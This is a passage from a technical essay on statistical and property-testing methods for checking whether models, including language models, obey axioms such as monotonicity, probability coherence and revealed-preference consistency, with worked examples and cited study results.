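Reused answers create a similar dependence. If a tester asks about all 4,950 pairs of 100 applications, the answers can be used to check all 161,700 triples for circular preferences. But each answer enters 98 triples, so 161,700 passes do not justify a bound of 3/161,700. At most 33 triples can be formed without using any application twice, and 33 independent passes give a bound of about 9%. The remaining triples add evidence, but the simple formula cannot measure how much.

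Results can also depend on the tests just before them, for instance if earlier answers stay in the prompt. Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the failure rate x and the probability λ that another failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if λ = x. If λ = 1, either all tests pass or all fail, so the probability of a clean run is 1 − x, however many tests are run. A system with a failure rate just above one in 10,000 would then pass them all with a probability just under 0.9999. Salako and Zhao suggest that, in practice, an unreliable system may pass a long run of tests because the tests are unrepresentatively easy or because the oracle misses failures.

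### Stopping early and starting again

A tester who has seen no violations can stop at any time and apply the formula to the passes so far. The resulting bound is too low only if the model passed a run of tests that it had less than a 5% chance of passing, so the risk of error stays below 5% whenever the tester stops.

Continuing to test after a violation can make a false claim more likely. One mistake is to restart the count after each violation and report the first clean stretch of 3,000 tests. A model with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% will produce such a stretch after about 19,100 tests on average, so a tester who keeps going will eventually get one. A subtler mistake is to extend the run. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 tests, extends the total to 4,740 after one violation, 6,290 after two and 7,750 after three, and claims a rate below 0.1% as soon as the ordinary bound allows it. If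 the model's rate is exactly 0.1%, the tester will make this false claim about 11% of the time, not 5%.

Sequential tests let the tester check the results repeatedly during testing. In the method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the tester chooses two violation rates to compare, say an unacceptable 0.1% and a comfortably low 0.02%, and keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008, because a pass is slightly more likely at the lower rate. Each violation multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or 0.2. If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long testing continues. The tester can therefore check the score after every case and reject a rate of 0.1% or more once it reaches 20. This takes 3,743 passes if there are no violations, about 750 more than the fixed plan,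 and each violation adds about 2,000 to the number of passes needed.

### Many axioms at once

If a model breaks each of 20 axioms at a rate of 0.1%, and the tester runs 3,000 independent tests of each, there is a 64% chance that the model passes every test of at least one axiom. The Bonferroni correction, which the previous section used for p-values, accounts for this. Dividing 5% by 20 gives 0.25%, and −ln(0.0025) is 5.99, so each bound only doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.2% for every axiom on which the model passed all the tests.

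The share of cases in which the model breaks any axiom is often the more useful quantity. Adding up 20 bounds of 0.2%, one for each axiom, shows only that this share is at most 4%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds in this way makes the result even more pessimistic. If the tester can check all 20 axioms on each generated case and 3,000 cases pass every check, the ordinary bound of 0.1% applies to the share itself.

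Choosing between models carries the same risk as testing many axioms. Among 20 models that each break an axiom in 0.1% of cases, on average one will pass all 3,000 tests. A funder that picks this model because it passed every test should test it again on new cases.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that the violation rate r is below some value, but it needs a prior, a distribution describing what the tester believed about r before the tests. A common choice is Beta(a, b), which is roughly equivalent to having seen a violations in a + b earlier tests. After n passes it becomes Beta(a, b + n). With a uniform prior, where a = b = 1, r has a 95% probability of being below about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the classical bound.

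Other priors give very different answers. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure gives a limit of 0.11%. Even priors that statisticians call noninformative give different limits, some of them arbitrarily close to zero. After 3,000 passes, the uniform prior gives a limit of 0.1% and another standard choice, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.064%.

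Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 healthy babies had correctly tested negative. Using the cautious bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their own estimate of 1 in 14,000 gives 5.3%. The higher rate looked prudent but made the illness seem less likely. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) make the general point that which prior is cautious depends on the claim.

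A prior can also give some probability to perfect obedience, r = 0. Suppose a tester gives this a 50% probability and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible rates. After 3,000 passes, they should be 99.97% sure that the model never breaks the axiom. With a different prior, which puts the other 50% on a rate of one in a million, the same passes raise their confidence only to 50.1%.

Few testers can defend one exact prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, requires only a partial statement of belief and then uses the least favourable prior that fits it. An example comes from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. An assessor is 75% sure that a system's failure rate is at most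 1 in 100,000, and wants to claim that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000. After n independent passes, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 passes, compared with about 30,000 for the classical bound.

Salako and Zhao show that if the assessor also suspects that the tests are positively correlated, the guaranteed confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. Even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should fail at some point in a very long run of independent tests, so an unbroken run of passes eventually becomes better evidence of correlated tests than of a good system. If the assessor is instead 75% confident that the system has no faults at all, confidence keeps rising but levels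 off. With a 5% suspicion of positive correlation, it levels off at about 94%. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they show that the tests do not all pass or fail together.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met the limits of clean runs long before anyone tested language models. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not an extravagant demand, since it still leaves a probability of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer at least one such failure in 30 years. They then calculate what failure-free testing can show. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

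t₀ / (t₀ + t).

With t = t₀, this probability is one half. A tester who wants even odds that a system will run for a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million hours without failure needs to have nearly that much confidence before testing begins.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion for a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. When failures are this rare, a run of passed tests does not even indicate the order of magnitude of their probability. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities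 of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that ordinary sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in either case the sample almost always contains zero events.

Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the problem. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini present from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

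One reply is that the argument depends on how fast a system can be tested. Butler and Finelli's flight software receives ten inputs per second, and they assume that testing runs at the same speed. They calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test still took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They set such systems aside because real-time software is rarely like this, but a grant-scoring model is. Suppose a funder scores 2,000 applications a year and will accept one violation per decade, counting one comparison per application. The tolerable rate is one in 20,000, and 60,000 independent passes can establish that the model meets it. By contrast, for a service that answers a billion questions a day, even one violation per million answers would mean 1,000 violations a day.

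In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their paper from two decades earlier, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster and cheaper computers have made far longer tests feasible. But they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test harness and the oracle can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, that others had read into the earlier paper. What testing can support depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014) takes a similar position in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

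Other evidence can supplement testing, but Littlewood and Strigini found in 1993 that it helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and the observer knew nothing beforehand about its success rate, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90% after eight successes. A proof can do more, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they saw more promise in treating proofs and careful design as evidence that a program has no faults, because a program without faults will not fail however long it runs.

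Salako and Zhao accept that a simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might be free of faults, but they don't accept this for the software of a self-driving car, which relies on machine learning. A language model that scores free text has no built-in guarantee like the one in Wang and Gupta's constrained model, so its tester has little reason to give much prior probability to a violation rate of exactly zero.

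## Few violations and nearness to obedience are different things

A model that makes yes/no decisions can break monotonicity in only one pair of applications out of a thousand and still be as far from obeying it as such a model can be. The violation rate is the share of pairs that break the rule, while nearness to obedience depends on how many of the model's answers would have to change to remove every violation.

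### Counting pairs and counting answers

Suppose an application either has or lacks each of n merits. The model funds or rejects each application, and always makes the same decision about the same application. There are 2ⁿ possible applications and n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ in exactly one merit. A pair breaks the axiom if the model funds the application without the extra merit and rejects the one with it.

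The *distance* from monotonicity is the smallest fraction of the 2ⁿ answers that would have to change to make the model monotone. The model is *ε-far* from monotone if this distance is at least ε.

A model that funds an application exactly when it lacks a data manager has reversed one merit. It violates the axiom only on pairs that differ in the data manager, which make up 1/n of all pairs. But these pairs do not overlap, and together they contain every application. At least one answer in each pair has to change, so half of all the answers have to change. No yes/no function can be further from monotone because, as Minzer (2025) points out in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*, either "fund everyone" or "reject everyone" agrees with at least half of any model's answers, and both are monotone.

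With 1,000 facts, the violation rate is 0.1% and the distance from obedience is 50%. This model passes 100 random tests about 90% of the time, and even 3,000 passes in a row barely rule it out.

A model at the other extreme funds every application except the one with all 1,000 merits. Changing that one answer would make the model obey the axiom, so its distance from obedience is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The answer causes violations in 1,000 pairs, which makes the violation rate twice the distance. A random sample of any practical size would almost certainly miss the fault, even though the model breaks the axiom by rejecting the best possible applicant.

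The table also includes a model that funds applications with at most half the merits, an example from *A o(n) monotonicity tester for Boolean functions over the hypercube* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2013). This model is about as far from monotone as the model with the reversed fact, but it breaks 25 times as many pairs when there are 1,000 facts.

| The model funds | Broken pairs, 3 facts | Answers to change, 3 facts | Broken pairs, 1,000 facts | Answers to change, 1,000 facts |
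|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications without a data manager | 4 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Applications with at most half the merits | 6 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 2.5% | 49% |
| All but the application with every merit | 3 of 12 | 1 of 8 | 2 in 10³⁰¹ | 1 in 10³⁰¹ |

Sorting the pairs by fact shows how the two measures are related. Roughgarden's lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) divide the pairs into n slices, one for each fact, and no two pairs in a slice overlap. Let rᵢ be the violation rate among pairs that differ in fact i. Then

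½ · (the largest rᵢ) ≤ distance ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ.

The lower limit holds because each broken pair in a slice needs its own changed answer. The argument for the upper limit is longer and is given below. The overall violation rate is the average of the rᵢ, so it can be low even when the model always gets one merit backwards. A tester who tries one pair for each fact, instead of drawing facts at random, is certain to find the reversed data manager within 1,000 pairs.

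### Property testers and the edge tester

Theorists study distance with *property testers*, which are randomised procedures that query a function and then accept or reject it. A tester for an axiom must accept with probability at least 2/3 if the function obeys the axiom, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the function is ε-far from obeying it. The 2/3 is a convention, because repeating the test and taking the majority verdict can make errors as rare as one likes. If a function breaks the axiom but is less than ε-far from obeying it, either verdict is acceptable, so a tester may accept the model that rejects only the perfect application.

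Goldreich, Goldwasser, Lehman and Ron introduced the problem of testing monotonicity in 1998, along with a simple solution, the *edge tester*. As *Beyond Talagrand Functions* (Chen, Waingarten and Xie, 2017) describes it, the tester picks one of the 2ⁿ possible applications and one of the n favorable facts, both uniformly at random. It adds the fact if the application lacks it and removes it otherwise, then queries the model on both versions. If the version with the fact does worse, it rejects the model. Otherwise it repeats the process, and accepts after a set number of rounds without a violation. The edge tester never rejects a monotone function, because it rejects only when it has found a counterexample.

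The number of rounds the test needs depends on how few pairs an ε-far function can break. Goldreich and colleagues worked this out with a sorting argument that repairs the function one fact at a time. They go through all the pairs that differ in fact 1 and swap the two answers wherever a pair is broken. Then they do the same for fact 2, and so on up to fact n.

Sorting by one fact never adds broken pairs for another. Among four applications that differ only in facts 1 and 2, suppose the model funds a of the two that lack fact 2 and b of the two that have it. If a is larger than b, at least a − b of the pairs that differ in fact 2 must be broken. After sorting by fact 1, exactly a − b of them are broken, or none if a is no larger than b. This is the smallest possible number, so sorting cannot have added any.

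So after n rounds the function is monotone, and the number of swaps was at most the number of pairs broken at the start. Each swap changes two answers. If the function was ε-far, at least ε · 2ⁿ answers changed, so at least ε · 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs were broken. A random pair is then broken with probability at least ε/n. All of t random pairs pass with probability at most

(1 − ε/n)ᵗ,

which falls below 1/3 once t reaches about 1.1 · n/ε. For 1,000 facts and ε = ½, that is 2,200 pairs, or 4,400 queries. For ε = 0.01 it is 110,000 pairs. The edge tester can't do much better in general, since the model with the reversed fact breaks only twice as many pairs as this argument guarantees.

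The guarantee becomes practical with fewer facts. Suppose there are 20 merits and the tester checks 150 random pairs for each, 3,000 in all. If every pair passes, the 20 violation rates add up to at most 2%, with 95% confidence. The model is then at most 2% away from monotone, and it breaks the rule for any single merit in at most 2% of cases.

### Fewer queries through longer jumps

For more than a decade nobody improved on n/ε. Then in 2013 Chakrabarty and Seshadhri showed that comparing applications that differ by several facts can work better. One of their examples is a model that requires more from applicants with one particular fact, such as having a data manager. Out of 1,000 other possible merits, an application needs at least 437 to be funded without a data manager, but at least 564 with one. Nearly all random applications have between 437 and 563 of these merits, so adding a data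 manager nearly always wrongly changes the decision from funding to rejection.

Adding one random merit exposes this about once in 1,000 tries. Adding 30 at once includes the data manager 3% of the time, and the other 29 are too few to clear the higher bar. Adding 200 would usually clear the bar and hide the fault, much as a higher income hid the effect of a longer contract in Sharma and Wehrheim's loan example. The best number of facts to add at once is therefore on the order of √n.

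The proof that long jumps work relies on a large set of broken one-fact pairs that don't overlap. The model that funds applications with at most half the merits has no such set, but it breaks so many one-fact pairs that the edge tester soon finds one. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri proved that every function far from monotone has either many broken one-fact pairs or a large set of broken ones that don't overlap. Their tester tosses a coin to choose between a one-fact pair and a long jump, and needs about n^(7/8) queries for a fixed ε. Chen, Servedio and Tan lowered this to n^(5/6) in 2014. In 2015 Khot, Minzer and Safra proved what is still the best upper bound, √n/ε² up to logarithmic factors.

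The newer tester's query count grows more slowly with n than the edge tester's, but faster as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 1,000 facts and ε = 0.1, the newer tester needs about 3,200 queries and the edge tester 10,000. At ε = 0.01, the newer tester needs about 320,000 and the edge tester 100,000. The edge tester, though the oldest method, may therefore be better for showing that a model is very close to monotone.

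### How a reversed fact can hide

Theorists prove that testers need a minimum number of queries by constructing two families of random functions, one monotone and one far from monotone, and showing that the answers to fewer queries look almost the same for both.

*Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} non-adaptive queries* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2018) explains an early pair of families, both made up of points schemes. Each fact adds its points to the total if the application has it and subtracts them if not, and the model funds applications whose total is not negative. In the monotone family, each fact is worth 1 or 3 points with equal probability. In the other, each is worth 7/3 points with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, so about 100 of 1,000 facts count against the applicant. The average is 2 and the average square is 5 in both families, so the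 totals follow nearly the same bell curve. By matching further averages of this kind, the paper proves that a tester needs almost √n queries if it fixes them all in advance.

An adaptive tester, which chooses later queries based on earlier answers, finds these reversed facts easily. *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity* (Belovs and Blais, 2015) describes one that starts with one rejected and one funded application. It queries a random mixture of the two, substitutes the mixture for whichever application got the same answer, and repeats until the two differ in a single fact. Changing that fact changes the decision, and the tester checks whether the change is in the right direction. In points schemes where no fact dominates, this catches a function far from monotone with constant probability after about log n queries for n facts, or roughly ten for 1,000 facts.

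Belovs and Blais then found functions on which this fails. In a slightly simplified version by Chen, Waingarten and Xie, the applications fall into a huge number of groups, each defined by √n randomly chosen facts that all its members have. Each group also has one secret fact. In the monotone family, the model funds the members that have this fact, and in the other family it funds those that lack it. To tell the families apart, a tester must compare two members of the same group that differ in the secret fact. Because the tester doesn't know which fact that is, it has a better chance of changing it by changing many facts at once. But removing many more than √n facts (√n is about 32 when n is 1,000) will almost certainly remove one that defines the group, and the answer then reveals nothing about the secret fact.

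A tester can get round this by adding facts, since that never removes a defining one. The tester then needs only about n^(1/4) queries for these functions, which matches the lower bound that Belovs and Blais proved. In 2017 Chen, Waingarten and Xie made adding many facts as risky as removing them by also requiring the members of a group to lack another √n facts. That raised the lower bound to about n^(1/3).

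*Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) nearly closed the gap. Its construction stacks more layers of such conditions and gives all the groups the same secret fact. Half of the groups, chosen at random, reward it and half penalise it, while in the monotone family every group has a fixed answer. When each group had its own secret, a tester could vary the same facts in many groups and expect to hit one of the secrets. With a shared secret this no longer helps, and the tester has to vary a substantial share of all n facts. Two layers give a bound of n^(1/3), four give n^(0.4), and more layers bring the exponent arbitrarily close to ½.

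Each added layer also brings the non-monotone functions closer to monotone, so a tester that uses fewer queries might still have existed for a fixed distance such as ε = 0.001. A month later, Minzer ruled this out for small enough fixed distances by combining many copies of a function into one whose distance from monotone is at least a fixed constant. For such a distance, every tester needs at least about n^(½ − o(1)) queries, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

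Since √1,000 is about 32, these lower bounds are hardly discouraging for someone who can make a few thousand queries. For generative models, the theory's assumptions are a bigger obstacle.

### What carries over to generative models

The theory assumes that the model is a fixed function, but a language model's answers can vary from run to run, as Cybenko, Ackerman and Lintilhac (2024) note in *TEL'M*. If the tester can read the probabilities of all six scores, the average score is a fixed number and the theory applies again. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012), also by Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, extends the n/ε bound for the edge tester from yes/no answers to numerical outputs such as this average. If the tester can only sample, the test needs many more calls. Detecting a drop of 0.1 in the average took about 640 runs per pair in the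 earlier example, so 2,200 pairs would need 1.4 million calls.

An option that takes less work is to have the model output a range of scores. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) gives a monotonicity tester for this case, which reports a violation only when the two ranges are in the wrong order and don't overlap. If an application gets 3 to 4 without the merit and 2 to 3 with it, the pair passes, because both scores could be 3. This rule avoids many false alarms but overlooks small drops.

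The second assumption, that all combinations of facts are equally likely, is harder to replace, and distance depends heavily on it. Suppose 99% of real applications include a data manager, and the model funds only those that don't. Rejecting the remaining 1% as well would make the model monotone, so its distance is 1% when measured on real applications, compared with 50% when all combinations are equally likely. In both cases, adding a data manager, which should count in an application's favor, makes the model reject any application it would otherwise have funded.

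Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, describe the dilemma this creates. A tester that works for every distribution needs a number of queries exponential in n, and so does checking whether the distribution is uniform. They propose testers that may abstain, but must give a verdict when the distribution is the expected one. For some simple properties, such as whether a model funds exactly the applications that meet a fixed list of conditions, the number of queries these testers need does not grow with n. For monotonicity, they proved that any such tester that fixes its queries in advance needs at least 2^(c · n^(1/4)) queries or samples, for some constant c > 0. It is not known whether a tester that chooses each query based on earlier answers could avoid this exponential growth.

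Only the edge tester's acceptance relies on the inputs being uniform. A broken pair refutes the axiom whatever the distribution.

Anyone who can prompt the model can usually choose queries freely, but an auditor who has only a funder's past decisions cannot. Among 2,000 recorded applications with 20 random yes/no facts each, about 38 pairs differ in exactly one fact. With 50 facts, the auditor could hardly test monotonicity, because there would be almost no such pairs and only about two pairs in which one application has all the merits of the other and more.

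Malware detection fits the theory better than grant scoring does, because a malware classifier can take a list of yes/no features and return a fixed verdict. Monotonicity is also a security property here. If adding features can never make a file look more harmless, an attacker can't disguise a malicious file just by adding things to it. But enforcing monotonicity can lower the detection rate. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that the rate fell by 13% when Incer and colleagues enforced it.

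The workshop paper *Research Report* (2024) tests for the property instead. It presents TEAIS (Test and Evaluation of AI Systems) and applies ideas from property testing to a classifier of PDF malware. Its new monotonicity tester works much like a mutation fuzzer, which randomly changes existing inputs to look for failures. The paper calls its results preliminary, so it shows how one might use such a tester on a real classifier, not how close to monotone these classifiers are. Lintilhac (2025), in *Property Testing AI*, argues more broadly that confidence intervals and independent sampling are not enough for complex properties of AI systems, and that property testing can help where they fall short.

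I think nearness to monotonicity is the wrong target for security. An attacker chooses files rather than drawing them at random and needs only one to get through, so a classifier that is very close to monotone may still be easy to fool. Nearness is more useful to a funder whose applicants aren't searching for the model's mistakes, although it counts every changed answer equally, however serious the error.

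## Consistency of probabilities and preferences

A set of forecasts can pass a check for negation errors and still be inconsistent in some other way. For stated probabilities and for choices under a budget, there are checks that detect any inconsistency in a finite set of answers. If the answers pass, then some coherent set of beliefs (for probabilities) or some utility function (for choices) fits all of them.

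Andrews proposes using these checks, which come from representation theorems, on language models. The best-known representation theorems require an agent's preferences in every conceivable comparison, which no tester can collect, so Andrews picks versions that apply to finite data. These show whether the answers collected so far are jointly consistent, but the model's next answer may conflict with them, so a claim about all questions still relies on sampling. Each batch of linked questions counts as one test, so a hundred batches of 25 choices provide a hundred tests rather than 2,500.

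### Probabilities that no bettor can exploit

Suppose a model gives each event Eᵢ a probability p(Eᵢ). A bet with stake bᵢ earns the bettor bᵢ · (1 − p(Eᵢ)) if the event happens and costs bᵢ · p(Eᵢ) if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The model's probabilities are *coherent* if some probability measure gives every event the probability that the model stated. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that they are coherent exactly when a bettor can make no Dutch book, the sure-win set of bets described earlier.

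Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee when the sizes of all the stakes add up to at most 1:

L(p) is the maximum, over stakes b with Σ |bᵢ| ≤ 1, of the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ · (1[Eᵢ happens] − p(Eᵢ)).

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, a bettor can guarantee a profit by staking half a pound against each. In effect, the model pays 30 pence for a ticket worth 50 pence if it rains and 25 pence for one worth 50 pence if it stays dry. It spends 55 pence and gets 50 back in either case, so it loses 0.05 per unit staked. No other stakes guarantee the bettor more per unit staked.

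The guaranteed loss of 0.05 is also the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which is 0.55 for rain and 0.45 for no rain and moves each probability by 0.05. The two figures always agree, because finding the best bets and finding the nearest coherent forecast are two forms of the same linear program. Whenever the guaranteed loss is 0.05, then, the forecasts can be made coherent by moving each probability by at most five percentage points.

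The complete check finds errors that simpler ones miss. Suppose only one of three candidates can win an election, and a model gives each a 50% chance. Any two of these forecasts are coherent, but all three add up to 150%, and the guaranteed loss is 0.17. If a model instead gives each of ten rival candidates a one-in-nine chance, any nine of the forecasts are coherent but all ten are not. The same construction works for any number of candidates, so coherence is not a k-safety property for any fixed k.

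A computer can solve the linear program quickly if there are few possible outcomes, but 20 logically unrelated events can combine in over a million ways. Andrews therefore suggests starting from a list of mutually exclusive cases, such as combinations of weather in Boston and New York, and building the events from those. The tester then also knows how the events are related without working it out from the wording.

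### Tests of forecasts, chess positions and bail decisions

Most researchers have tested selected rules instead of full coherence. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts on 1,220 versions of 380 questions. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
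| An event and its opposite have probabilities that add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for successive years move only in the possible direction, as with world records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. The rows are hard to compare, though. For the negation rule, a violation was strong if the probabilities of an event and its negation added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. For Bayes' rule, Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as strong.

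They also tried to reduce the violations with instructions. When they told GPT-4 to come up with the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and it did no better on Bayes' rule.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero failed far less often. Besides mirrored positions, Fluri and colleagues tested positions with only one legal move, where the evaluation should be the same before and after the move. The evaluation changed by more than 0.25 in 0.05% of 400,000 such positions. It changed by that much in 0.2% of positions after Leela's recommended move, and in 0.6% of 200,000 pawnless positions after the board was rotated or reflected. In one game, Leela recommended a move for Black, then cut its estimate of Black's chance of winning from 68% to zero after the move was played. Searching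 eight times as many positions reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

In the paper's tests of legal decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants from the COMPAS data, using each defendant's record and ten altered versions of it. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it to the same defendant with a worse one. A smaller model, trained to detect human rights violations in court cases, rarely changed its verdict when a random fact was reworded. Rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts.

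Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these separate scores with a common measure, the profit a trader could make from inconsistent forecasts. They treat each forecast as the price in a market where a trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever happens. If a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns about 0.01 whether or not it rains.

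The arbitrage metric differs from Andrews's guaranteed loss for probabilities near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for an event and 0.01 for its opposite add up to 0.9, and forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 1.1. Both totals are off by 0.1, and the guaranteed loss is 0.05 in both cases, but the arbitrage metric is more than five times as high for the first pair. That seems right for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

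Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets of linked questions, 2,000 from prediction markets and 3,000 from news articles. A forecaster failed a set if its inconsistency score reached 0.01, for example by giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation tests built from market questions and 52% of those built from news. It failed 24% and 23%, respectively, of the tests of the rule on the probability that two events both happen. Language models wrote and vetted the linked questions, so some of these failures may be false alarms.

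All the questions had known answers, so Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Across forecasters, the overall arbitrage metric correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions, compared with 0.55 and 0.38 for error rates on a general knowledge test. The correlations varied widely between rules. They were 0.92 and 0.71 for P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B), but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation.

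One possible reason is that a forecaster can satisfy some rules without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three of their checks, including negation. In fact, it passes seven of the ten. It fails the conditional rule just given, the version of that rule for three events, and the rule that P(A or B) equals P(A) plus P(B and not A). On the news questions, those three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy, between 0.63 and 0.75.

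Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several linked questions and adjusts its answers until they fit together. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. Improving consistency by training for accuracy seems to work better. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of events reduced its arbitrage violations, although the training did not target consistency.

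### Choices that some utility function explains

For preferences, the complete check uses choices under a budget. In round t, the model faces prices pₜ and buys a bundle xₜ (a list of quantities) at a total cost of pₜ · xₜ. If another bundle xₛ would have cost no more at those prices, the model could have bought xₛ but chose xₜ, so economists call xₜ *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ. If xₛ is also directly revealed preferred to xᵣ, then xₜ is revealed preferred to xᵣ through a chain.

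The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then

pₛ · xₜ ≥ pₛ · xₛ.

GARP requires that if a model's choices show that it likes some bundle at least as much as xₛ, that bundle must not have been cheaper than xₛ when the model bought xₛ. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave utility function that rises with quantity explains them all. Without the requirement that utility rise with quantity, a function that gives every bundle the same number would explain any choices.

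Suppose a model has £10 to spend in each of three rounds, and can buy whole boxes of fruit or parts of boxes:

| Round | Apples, per box | Pears, per box | Plums, per box | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £10 | £8 | £12 | One box of apples |
| 2 | £12 | £10 | £8 | One box of pears |
| 3 | £8 | £12 | £10 | One box of plums |

In round 1 the model could have bought the pears and kept £2, so it prefers the apples to the pears. By the same reasoning, it prefers pears to plums in round 2. GARP requires that apples cost at least £10 when the model buys plums, but apples cost £8 in round 3. It takes all three rounds to break the axiom, because any two of them are consistent.

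Afriat's theorem also shows why no utility function can fit. If one did, there would be a utility uₜ for each bundle and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra pound in round t, such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ · (pₜ · xₛ − pₜ · xₜ) for every pair of rounds.

Here the pears' utility must be at least 2λ₁ below that of the apples, the plums' at least 2λ₂ below that of the pears, and the apples' at least 2λ₃ below that of the plums. Together, these inequalities would require the apples' utility to be lower than itself. If the choices satisfy GARP, a computer can solve the corresponding inequalities to find one of the many utility functions that fit the choices.

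### Measuring how badly choices fail

GARP either holds or fails, so economists measure the severity of a failure separately, most often with the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Afriat also introduced. It weakens GARP by counting xₜ as preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most a fraction e of what the model spent on xₜ. The CCEI is the largest e at which the choices satisfy this weaker axiom. In the fruit example, each rejected box cost £8 when the model spent £10, so the CCEI is 0.8.

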